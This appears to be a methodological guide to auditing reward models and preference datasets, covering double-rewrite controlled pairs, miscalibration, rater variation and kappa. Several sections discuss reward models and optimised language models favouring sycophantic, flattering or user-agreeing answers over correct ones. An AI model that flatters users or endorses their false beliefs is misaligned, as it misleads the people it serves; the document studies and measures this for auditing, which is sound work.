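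2. A language model looks at five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what separates the answers, for example "uses emojis". A second language model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers discard the feature if these judgements don't correlate significantly with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features survive.
3. For each surviving feature, a logistic regression predicts the label from the feature and the difference in word count. The researchers convert the coefficient into a change in win rate at constant length.

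Because step 3 considers each feature separately, features that occur together can appear to explain the same preference. When the researchers put each dataset's ten strongest features into one regression, 47 of the 50 features across five datasets remained significant, so overlap is not a serious problem for the main findings. They excluded prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because embeddings contain little information about whether an answer is right.

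On average, the features captured 67% of the improvement over chance that a trained reward model achieved, but on HH-RLHF they captured only 30%. One likely reason is that the embeddings represent the answers without the prompt. Features that combined prompt and answer improved prediction on HH-RLHF more than on most other datasets. Whether an answer agrees with the user also depends on both, so an auditor interested in flattery should code it directly, as Sharma and Bhattacharjee did, and use the autoencoder to look for unexpected features.

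### What a dataset can measure and what its raters prefer

Movva and colleagues distinguish *measurable preferences*, the ways in which the two answers in a pair differ, from *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict the label. If the two answers in every pair hedge equally, the labels contain no information about hedging, and a coefficient near zero would be meaningless.

How answers vary depends on who or what wrote them. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instructions, which asked them to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately different values, so they differed in content, such as whether they stressed social justice or practical steps. The first two steps of the method need no labels,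 so an auditor can check whether the answers vary enough before paying raters.

Across the seven datasets, raters consistently preferred direct answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 percentage points. Most other preferences varied by dataset, and some reversed. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users liked a critical stance, while Community Alignment raters had a 12-point preference for optimistic answers that left out criticism.

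Hedging shows how much the exact definition matters:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's circumstances | +1 (not significant) |

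The first two rows suggest that people dislike hedging. PRISM raters, discussing subjects such as abortion and religion, disliked both a firm opinion and a refusal to give one.

The coefficients describe correlations, as Movva and colleagues stress, and the obvious reading can be wrong. Answers that mentioned environmental sustainability lost 34 points in Community Alignment, although 75% of its raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that people who had asked for help with a formal outfit or a first website just didn't want a paragraph on sustainability. A reward model can still learn the correlation and apply it to a prompt about climate policy, so an auditor needs to read the pairs behind every large coefficient.

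### Opposite preferences that are the same preference

How the auditor codes a feature can determine whether raters look divided or united. Suppose half the raters are on the left and half on the right, and each picks the answer closer to their own politics 70% of the time. If the auditor codes whether an answer leans left, raters on the left choose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time and those on the right choose it 30% of the time. The pooled coefficient is zero, and the variance in these rates between raters is 0.04, the same as in a population with a stable split. If the auditor instead codes whether an answer agrees with the rater's politics, every rater has the same coefficient, 0.85, and there is no split.

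Both descriptions are accurate, but they imply different remedies. The first suggests giving each side the content it prefers, while the second suggests that raters share a preference for answers that agree with them, which personalisation would reinforce. Movva and colleagues found that several coefficients in Community Alignment, including the one for sustainability, varied significantly with raters' politics. A finding like that is a reason to recode the answers by whether they agree with the rater before concluding that raters want different things.

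Recoding requires knowing what each rater believes and having answers on both sides of each question. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray (2026) had 7,434 people make 208,152 evaluations of AI answers to politically charged questions. The paper defines a neutral answer as one that wins high and balanced approval from opposing groups, and it reports that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama lean liberal. In a dataset built from such answers, conservative raters would seldom see one that agreed with them, so even a strong preference for agreement would be hard to measure.

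### Mixed pairs

Shapira and colleagues define a statistic for this kind of bias. It applies to prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. A *mixed pair* consists of one answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. If p is the probability that raters prefer the endorsing answer, the mixed-pair bias statistic for Bradley–Terry is

B = average over mixed pairs of ln(p / (1 − p))

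If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, B equals the gap between an ideal reward model's average scores for endorsing and correcting answers. Light optimisation therefore makes a language model more sycophantic when B is positive. If the fit is imperfect, a positive B still implies a positive gap as long as B is large compared with the Bradley–Terry model's errors on mixed pairs.

B depends on the user's stance, not on a side of the debate. One user may write that raising the minimum wage always destroys jobs, and another that it never does. Raters can favour the answer that agrees with the user in both cases, so a dataset balanced between the two sides could still train a reward model to favour agreement.

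B can be negative even when endorsing answers usually win. Suppose they win 60% of the votes in nine out of ten mixed pairs and 1% in the tenth, perhaps because the endorsement in that pair is dangerous. They win 54% of votes overall, and a regression with agreement as its only feature gives a positive coefficient. But the log-odds are +0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so their average, B, is about −0.1. Extreme log-odds also make B hard to estimate. With four raters per pair, any unanimous vote gives infinite log-odds, so the auditor has to estimate p with a model that pools similar pairs.

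### When the prompt's author labels the answers

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why B might be positive. A rater may like the more supportive answer without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and choose the answer that seems true. The second, which they call self-agreement, should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. They conjecture, but do not test, that labelling by prompt writers produces more sycophantic reward models than labelling by independent raters.

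Existing datasets don't settle whether the conjecture is right. Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers in their own conversations, has the large margin for invalid moral claims, which fits the conjecture. But Community Alignment raters also started their own conversations, and they showed almost no preference for agreement. The four answers they compared came from one model and were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, so raters may have had few chances to show a preference. The datasets also differ in their prompts, raters and instructions.

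A direct test would be to ask several strangers whether they believe the user's claim, then have them and the prompt's author judge the same mixed pairs. Suppose prompt authors choose the endorsing answer 65% of the time, strangers who share the belief 63%, and strangers who don't 40%. Raters' preference for answers that match their own beliefs would then explain nearly all of the tilt, and assigning raters who know the subject would remove much of it. If strangers who reject the belief instead chose the endorsing answer 60% of the time, they would be rewarding answers for supporting the user even when they disagree with the claim, and better-informed raters would make little difference.

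## Testing whether the reward model exaggerates what people prefer

If raters choose the longer answer 58% of the time, an accurate reward model will favour longer answers too. To test whether it favours them more strongly than people do, auditors give both the same controlled pairs, in which the two answers differ mainly in one feature, such as length.

### Controlled pairs and the double rewrite

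To make a controlled pair, an auditor asks a language model to rewrite an answer, for example to make it more flattering and change nothing else. But the language model will usually also correct the spelling and tidy the layout. If the auditor compares the original with this rewrite and those extra changes raise the score, the auditor will attribute the gain to flattery.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting twice. The second rewrite reverses the first, and the auditor compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. Because both versions have passed through the language model, both have the corrected spelling. For an answer that was flattering to begin with,

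effect of flattery = score(flattery removed, then restored) − score(flattery removed)

and for an answer that was plain to begin with,

effect of flattery = score(flattery added) − score(flattery added, then removed)

The auditor averages these effects over many answers.

Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate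 got worse, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The proof that the method works assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and that these change the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the feature. The first assumption could easily fail for length. If the language model adds facts when it lengthens an answer and drops them when it shortens one, the longer version will always contain more information, and the second rewrite won't cancel the difference. No formula can detect this, so someone has to read a sample of the pairs.

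Adding a feature can also have a larger or smaller effect than removing it. A developer who worries that a language model will start padding its answers should look at the effect of adding padding to concise answers.

When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than in a simple comparison of long and short answers. Some of the apparent length bias had come from the evaluation data. One reward model had been designed to reduce the length bias of another, and its improvement was also smaller than in the simple comparison. The method is cheap, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

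### What people and reward models chose

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites to compare models with people on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs and collected three human judgements per pair, with a tie option. Online participants judged every feature except vagueness, which three of the paper's authors judged because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

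The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, and three general-purpose language models acting as judges. They reported two measures:

- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five features. It was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, 40.6% for flattery and 12.6% for structure. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for the human majority. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. They chose the version with lists about as often as people did, and the more flattering version slightly less often. The correlations reported earlier,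 −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models, come from the same pairs.

The language models acting as judges chose the flattering version in about 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. An auditor who replaces human raters with a language model could therefore find a preference for flattery that neither the raters nor the reward model has.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the training data to see where the reward models might have learned to favour these features. Raters had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The preference for structure helps explain why reward models and people agreed about lists. The result for jargon suggests confounding. Raters slightly favoured jargon in ordinary answers, perhaps because experts use it, but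 rejected it in nearly four-fifths of the controlled pairs. A reward model that learned the average pattern would favour jargon in both cases.

### How a perfect reward model can look biased

Miscalibration compares the model's yes-or-no choice with the majority's, so it discards how divided people were. This is a serious flaw when trying to tell reward model bias from disagreement among annotators. The following calculation, which Bharadwaj and colleagues do not make, shows the effect.

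Suppose that on every pair, each rater picks the flattering answer with probability 0.65. A perfect reward model gives that answer a higher score on every pair, by ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62 points. But the majority of three raters picks the flattering answer only when at least two of them do, which happens with probability

3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ = 0.72

The model therefore disagrees with the majority on 28% of pairs, even though it has made no errors. If raters pick the flattering answer with probability 0.52, the figure rises to 47%. With nine raters per pair instead of three, the 28% falls to 17%, so the measure depends partly on the number of raters.

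Skew has the same problem. In the first example, the perfect reward model chooses flattery in 100% of pairs, the majority of three in 72%, and individual raters in 65%. Comparing these figures would wrongly suggest that the model exaggerates people's preference. Skew and miscalibration also can't detect real exaggeration in this example. A reward model that scored flattery 5 points higher on every pair, and so predicted that over 99% of raters would choose it, would have the same 100% skew and 28% miscalibration as the perfect one.

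A figure clearly above 50% can't arise this way, because a perfect reward model gives the higher score to the answer most of the rater population prefers, and a random panel of three will favor that answer at least half the time. With 100 pairs, though, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so 53% would not be clear evidence.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report how often their raters agreed, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. If a share p of the population favours one version, the expected agreement is 1 − p(1 − p), which is 75% when raters choose at random. We can use the agreement rate to calculate how much miscalibration a perfect reward model would show, but only within a range, because disagreement could be spread evenly over the pairs or concentrated in some of them.

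| Feature | Agreement among raters | Miscalibration of a perfect reward model | Reported miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 80.7% | 17–39% | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 77.3% | 28–45% | Above 50% |
| Length | 71.9% | About 50% | Under 44% |
| Flattery | 74.1% | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | 85.7% | 8–29% | Above 50% |

The ranges are approximate because the agreement rates leave out pairs with ties or fully split votes. The reported figure for length can be calculated from the average and the figures for the other four features.

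For flattery and length, the participants agreed with each other no more often than they would have by chance. The 40.6% miscalibration on flattery is therefore not evidence that the reward models were biased. Either most participants were close to indifferent or they were deeply divided, and three votes per pair are too few to tell which. The rewriting instructions asked for flattery that was not "over the top", so many pairs may have differed too little for people to care.

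Vagueness is the clearest case of bias added by the reward model, because the reported figure is more than 20 points above the highest a perfect model would produce. The main reservation is that the three raters, who co-wrote a paper about superficial preferences, probably dislike vague answers more than most users do. A reward model that accurately predicted ordinary users' preferences might still often disagree with these raters.

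For jargon and length, the skews are more informative than the miscalibration. A perfect reward model chooses the version with a feature only on pairs where most raters favour it, and on those pairs a majority of three raters will choose it at least half the time. So, apart from sampling error, the model can't choose the feature more than twice as often as the human majority does. The reward models chose jargon 2.3 times as often. They chose length 1.8 times as often, which is possible for a perfect model only if raters split almost evenly on 60% of the pairs and mostly rejected the longer version on the rest. In that case, raters would have agreed about 79% of the time, but they agreed only 72% of the time. Both skews therefore probably include some bias added by the models, but 100 pairs per feature are too few to say how much.

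### Comparing probabilities with individual votes

The remedy is to compare the average probability that the reward model predicts with the share of individual raters who choose the feature. In the flattery example, a perfect reward model predicts 65% and individual raters choose flattery 65% of the time, so the difference is zero. A reward model that scores flattery 2 points higher predicts 88%, which exaggerates the preference by 23 percentage points. Subtracting 58% from 70% to apportion a lean, as we did earlier, is valid only if the 70% is an average predicted probability and the 58% is a share of individual votes.

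The test has four steps:

1. Give each controlled pair to several raters, in random order, and publish every vote instead of only the majority.
2. Convert the reward model's score gap on each pair into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. Average these probabilities over all pairs, and subtract the share of individual votes for the feature, counting a tie as half a vote.
4. Repeat the comparison for each type of prompt, because exaggeration on some prompts can cancel out the opposite error on others.

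Reward models use very different scales, which complicates the second step. Fein and colleagues found that the average gap between good and bad answers on the same benchmark ranged from 0.005 points for one reward model to about 20 for another. If these gaps are converted directly into probabilities, the first model always gives each answer about a 50% chance of being preferred, while the second nearly always gives one answer a chance close to 100%. An auditor can correct for this by multiplying all of a reward model's gaps by one constant, chosen so that its probabilities fit individual votes on ordinary pairs it was not trained on. Any exaggeration that remains on the controlled pairs is specific to the feature. The unscaled gaps still matter for reinforcement learning, where larger gaps create a stronger push towards everything the reward model scores highly.

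Skew is still useful for predicting what best-of-N selection will do, because selection depends only on which answer scores higher. If a perfect reward model always scores a flattering answer 0.62 points above a plain one, best-of-2 selection will pick the flattering answer every time, even though 35% of raters prefer the plain one. The selection method causes this amplification, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't prevent it.

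Three votes on each of 100 pairs give a standard error of about 3 to 5 percentage points for the human share, depending on how strongly raters on the same pair agree. This is small enough to detect an exaggeration of 20 points but not one of 5. Using 400 pairs would roughly halve the standard error.

Language researchers have been making similar criticisms of majority votes for longer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring a classifier's confidence against the majority label makes no theoretical sense when people inherently disagree. They propose comparing the classifier with the human votes on each item: how often people chose each label, how the labels rank, and how spread out the votes are. This requires many votes per item, unlike the averages above, which need only a few.

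The majority's choice can be a better target than the vote share when a question has a right answer and people's mistakes are random. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that the majority then becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows. If each judge picks the correct answer 65% of the time, the majority of 101 judges is correct more than 99% of the time. A reward model that predicted 65% would be accurate about individual judges but would greatly understate the probability that the majority's answer is correct. So when one answer flatters the user by endorsing a factual error, the reward model should score the answers by correctness. If it scores the flattering answer higher, the individual vote share is still needed to tell whether the error came from the model or the raters.

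### Why an even split is the wrong target

Some tests of reward models use no human votes on the pairs being compared. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took answers that contained a formatting feature, such as bold text or a list, and made a copy of each without it. They made 200 pairs for each feature and treated a 50% win rate for the formatted version as unbiased. One reward model preferred bold text in 98% of pairs but lists in 50.5%. Another preferred lists in 68.5%, and a version of it that developers had retrained to remove other biases preferred them in 84%.

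These results show that formatting affects the score, but not that reward models exaggerate how much people prefer it. If 60% of people prefer an answer with bold text, a perfect reward model will score that answer higher on nearly every pair. A reward model that scored it higher on only half the pairs would fail to reflect that preference.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to create a bias. They removed every training pair that contained the feature, then added pairs in which the answer with the feature always won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs, the win rate rose from 51% to 77.5% for lists and from 57.5% to 88% for bold text.

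The added pairs were the only training examples that showed how raters felt about lists, and they all favoured lists, so the reward model was learning what its labels implied. The result doesn't show that reward models turn tiny imbalances into large biases. Among pairs that differ in a given feature, an auditor should therefore look at the share of votes that go to the response with that feature, however small a part of the dataset those pairs are.

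### Tests that use questions with known answers

Fein and colleagues also avoided human votes, by using questions with known answers. They tested five reward models, four of them recent, on three kinds of bias.

To test the effect of length, they first measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution to a school mathematics problem, about 170 words long, above an incorrect one of similar length. Then they had a language model pad the correct solution to about 480 words and measured again. To test the effect of hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and left the incorrect one unhedged. To test the effect of agreement, they kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

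| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is padded | Change when it is hedged | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +34 | −9 | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −12 | −31 | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −14 | −23 | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25 | −23 | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −8 | −27 | 31% | 89% |

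The changes are in percentage points. Padding raised DeBERTa's accuracy from chance to 84%. The developers of the four recent models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. Subtracting a length penalty on the assumption that every reward model scores long answers too highly would make these four worse.

In the last two columns, the AllenAI model nearly always sides with a user who is right and usually sides with one who is wrong, so it seems to follow the user. DeBERTa sides with the user about 60% of the time whether the user is right or wrong, although it ranked the correct answer first on all of these questions when there was no suggestion. Any suggestion appears to disrupt its scoring, which is a different fault from favouring agreement.

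All of these are errors, whatever raters think. But without human votes on the same pairs, the experiments can't show whether the reward models added the errors or learned them from human labels. For example, raters in HH-RLHF also marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, so some of the 23-point average penalty for hedging could come from labels like theirs. To find out, an auditor would have to show people the hedged correct answer and the confident wrong one, then compare the share who chose the wrong answer with the probability the reward model gave that choice.

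Fein and colleagues also found that scores depend on how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations were about 0.1 on average but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. This resemblance could distort an ordinary comparison of long and short answers if one language model wrote most of the long ones. Double rewriting reduces this risk because the same language model produces both versions.

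### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

A reward model may match its raters on the training data but rely on cruder cues elsewhere. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) tested this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* with the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets. They trained the same small reward model separately on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset. Each pair of answers appeared in 20 of the subsets, so they could compare predictions for that pair from the 20 models trained on it and the five that were not. They then estimated how much features of the answers and information about the raters affected the accuracy of these predictions.

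Length and complexity had more than twice as much effect on unseen pairs as on seen ones in PRISM (0.36 against 0.15 on the study's scale) and twice as much in Community Alignment (0.20 against 0.10). On unseen pairs, the reward models did well when raters had chosen the longer or more complex answer and badly when they had chosen the simpler one. The models learned the cases in which raters chose the simpler answer mostly by memorising them. Similarly, they readily predicted that raters would choose an answer that did what the user asked, but had to memorise the cases in which raters preferred a refusal.

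Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation, but a good predictor should rely partly on length. If raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time and nothing else about a new pair is informative, the best guess is always the longer one. The reward models predicted only 63% of unseen choices correctly in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment, so they had few other useful cues. Whether they exaggerated the preference for length depends on the probabilities they gave, not on whether they used length. There is some evidence that memorising the training data reduced accuracy, which was slightly higher after a single pass through the data, at 65% and 72%.

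Again, the reward models show no sign of exaggerating people's preference for flattery. The measures of sycophancy had very little effect overall. On unseen pairs, the reward models were markedly worse at predicting raters' choices when raters preferred an answer that uncritically adopted the user's framing over one that didn't. If anything, the models underestimated how much raters liked such answers. This agrees with the results on the controlled pairs, where reward models chose flattery slightly less often than people did.

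The strongest influence in PRISM was which of 21 language models had written each answer. The reward model never saw the language models' names, so it must have inferred them from style. Its ranking of the language models was close to the raters' ranking, so the identity of the model that wrote an answer is a useful cue on average. But the cue fails when a usually weak model writes the better answer, and these cases caused a large drop in accuracy on unseen pairs. If the language models that raters prefer also write longer answers, a reward model that recognises them will appear to favour length.

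The reward models were small, but a reduced version of the experiment with a larger one led to the same conclusions. The researchers did not edit the answers, so the effects are only associations. The main lesson for an audit is to use prompts and answers that were not in the reward model's training data, because tests on training pairs could make its reliance on length look weaker than it is.

In Community Alignment, where a single language model wrote all the answers, the raters mattered more. The reward models were much worse at predicting unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these raters' English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of these raters had joined in a second round of recruitment. They may have wanted different answers from everyone else, or something about the second round may have changed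 how people chose. An auditor can't tell which from the reward models' errors, and so has to compare the raters directly.

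## Comparing raters to see whether the preference is shared or divides them

A 60% win rate for longer answers could mean that nearly everyone mildly prefers them, or that one group of raters likes them and a smaller group doesn't. To tell which, an auditor estimates how strongly each rater favours length and measures how much the estimates vary. The estimates will vary by chance even if all raters have identical preferences, so the auditor needs to know how much variation chance would produce.

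### Why raw rates exaggerate the differences

Suppose 100 raters all choose the longer answer with probability 0.6, and each judges 25 pairs. About 15 of them will choose it in fewer than half of their pairs, and about 15 will choose it in at least 18. A chart of the raters' individual rates would seem to show that some raters dislike length and others strongly prefer it, although they all have the same preference.

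The variance of the raw rates is the true variance between raters plus the sampling variance from having few labels per rater. For rates near 60%, the sampling variance is about 0.24 divided by the number of labels per rater, or 0.0096 for 25 labels. If the raw rates have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points (a variance of 0.0196), subtracting 0.0096 leaves 0.01, so the true standard deviation is about 10 points. With only five labels per rater, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 22 points.

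### A coefficient for each rater

The regression we used to measure the lean in the labels gave every rater the same coefficient for the feature. A random-slope regression lets it vary:

P(rater j prefers A to B on pair i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_j + v_i + (b + u_j) × feature difference + c × control differences)))

Here b is the average coefficient and u_j is how far rater j departs from it. The term a_j captures rater j's habit of picking the left-hand answer, and v_i captures anything else that makes A better than B on pair i. The regression assumes the u_j are normally distributed around zero and estimates their standard deviation, σ.

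Comparing σ with b shows whether raters differ in degree or in direction. If b is 0.41 and σ is 0.2, only about 2% of raters have a negative coefficient, meaning they prefer the shorter answer, so the preference for length is shared. If σ is 1.0 instead, about 34% of raters prefer the shorter answer.

The regression also pulls each rater's estimate towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. The pull is stronger for raters who have given fewer labels, because an extreme score from a few labels is more likely to be luck than an extreme preference. Suppose the average rate is 60%, raters' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one rater chose the longer answer 80% of the time. The best estimate of that rater's true rate is about 66% if the 80% comes from 10 labels, 70% if from 25, and 76% if from 100.

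Ignoring differences between raters can also make an average look more certain than it is. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked people to choose between stories written by different language models. In 12 of 18 comparisons, votes varied more by rater than by story pair. When the researchers resampled only the story pairs, GPT-5's stories beat GPT-4o's in at least 99.9% of resamples, but the result was no longer significant once they accounted for variation between raters. More labels from the same few people would not have helped much, because the uncertainty was about how other people would choose.

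An auditor may then want to explain the differences by age, politics or education. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed ratings of harmful language with a regression that included a separate term for each rater. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that adding the rater terms may have removed them. They did find that hateful words affected older raters' judgements more than younger raters'. An auditor who compared only the groups' average ratings could miss this difference in slope.

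### The shuffling test

A regression may return a positive σ even when raters don't differ, so the auditor needs a baseline for comparison and can get one by shuffling rater identities within each pair. If three of four raters chose the longer answer, the shuffle keeps the three-to-one vote but randomly reassigns the four votes among the same four people. Every pair keeps its split and every rater keeps the same number of labels, but any consistency in a rater's choices across pairs disappears. The auditor recalculates the spread between raters, repeats this several thousand times, and counts how often a shuffled dataset has a spread at least as large as the real one.

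In the milder split from earlier, half the raters choose the longer answer 80% of the time and half choose it 40% of the time. With 25 labels per rater, their raw rates have a standard deviation of about 22 points. Shuffling reduces this to about 10 points, and with 100 raters nearly every shuffle gives a figure between 8 and 12. If all the raters had the same 60% preference, the unshuffled figure would also be about 10.

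Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, ran this kind of test on the explanations that four annotators wrote for their judgements about pairs of sentences. In both datasets, the annotators' styles, measured by features such as length and use of negation, differed substantially more than they did in 5,000 shuffles. A classifier identified the writer of a single explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time when it used the average of 50 explanations by the same person. Writing habits may be more consistent than preferences between answers, so an auditor could need even more labels per rater.

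The test needs several identified raters on each pair, and few datasets provide them. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, points out that PRISM has only one rater per conversation and that the public release of HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, leaves out rater identities. The test also can't detect raters who disagree about which prompts deserve a long answer but choose long answers equally often overall.

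A significant result doesn't prove that raters have opposite preferences. Suppose 70% of raters choose the longer answer 75% of the time and the other 30% click at random. The shuffling test will correctly show that raters differ, but nobody prefers short answers. The random-slope regression would wrongly imply that about 6% of raters do, because it assumes that coefficients are normally distributed, and a normal distribution with the same mean and spread puts about 6% of raters below zero. Before reporting opposite preferences, the auditor should check that some raters with many labels have coefficients clearly below zero.

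### Kappa

Published studies usually summarise agreement in one number, often Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each choose the longer answer 60% of the time, they will agree on 52% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For graded labels, quadratic weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four steps on a five-point scale counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

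An auditor can't tell from a low kappa why raters disagree. If we calculate chance agreement from the overall win rate, kappa is zero both for the noisy raters, who share the same mild preference, and for the two camps, who have opposite firm preferences.

High reliability can also mislead, because a panel's average can be reliable even when its members want different things. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate AI answers presented as text or speech. For text, one person's rating had a reliability of 0.24, where 1 is perfect, while the average of about nine ratings reached 0.74. Averaging cancels out differences between raters, whether those differences come from carelessness or taste.

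### What explains disagreement in two preference datasets

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, is the most detailed study of why raters disagree. It examines two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in scores. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

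The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
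| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than raters' errors. They also trained reward models to predict a range of scores instead of a single score.

The evidence doesn't establish that the raters' tastes differ, because errors alone could produce the disagreement rates. If four raters all prefer the same answer but each independently picks the wrong one 12% of the time, they will split on 40% of pairs. With three raters, a 9% error rate gives about 25%. Errors spread evenly across pairs would probably produce higher kappas than the reported ones, so raters must have disagreed more on some pairs than on others. But they could have done so because the answers in those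 pairs were nearly equal in quality or because their tastes differed.

The differences that the categories describe may not be what the raters responded to, because three of the paper's authors assigned the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the raters for their reasons or retesting them. Agreement among the three was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They also categorised only pairs on which raters disagreed. If 40% of the pairs that raters agreed on also differed noticeably in verbosity, then finding verbosity in 38% of the disagreements would be no evidence that it caused them.

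The taxonomy does show that many disputed pairs differ in ways reasonable people could disagree about, so discarding every minority vote as a mistake is unjustified. It also gives an auditor hypotheses to test. For example, if verbosity divides raters, those who chose the 53-word answer about necklaces should tend to choose short answers elsewhere, which the auditor can check with the shuffling test.

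Some evidence suggests that uncertainty and partial reading contribute to disagreement. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), three people judged each of 1,000 pairs in an interface that blurred the text until they moved the mouse over it. Raters agreed less on pairs when they took longer to read them or went back and forth more often, which suggests hesitation. They also tended to skip the later parts of answers. Someone who reads half of a long answer may miss the part that another rater liked, and the two will seem to disagree about length. The blurred text may have encouraged skipping, though, and none of these patterns rules out differences in taste.

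### Separating taste from ambiguity

An auditor can test for ambiguity by clarifying the prompt and seeing whether raters still disagree. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They had GPT-4o classify 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to evaluate language models. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some prompts in more than one category.

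They then showed human judges the same answers with and without added context, such as the user's expertise or the level of detail wanted. Across three pairs of language models, context raised agreement from 71% to 75%, from 66% to 71% and from 71% to 74%. None of these increases was statistically significant. A two-to-one vote counts as 67% on this measure, so a lot of disagreement remained. Agreement rose by 8 to 11 points with language models as judges, so an auditor who used them in place of people could overestimate how much ambiguity matters.

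Even the small human gains are hard to interpret. Judges who saw the context first had to check whether each answer met every stated requirement. This checklist could have raised agreement by giving the judges the same criteria, even if they had already understood the original prompt the same way.

A more focused test would clarify one thing at a time and leave out the checklist:

1. Choose pairs on which raters split, and rewrite each prompt to settle one open question. "Pretend you are a postgresql server" might become "Reply only with what a PostgreSQL terminal would display".
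2. Randomly assign raters to the original or the clarified prompt, and show both groups the same two answers.
3. Compare between-rater agreement and σ in the two groups.

If σ falls from 1.0 to 0.3, most of the stable disagreement among raters probably came from different assumptions about what users wanted. If it stays near 1.0, differences in taste are the more likely explanation, as long as the rewrite settled the right question.

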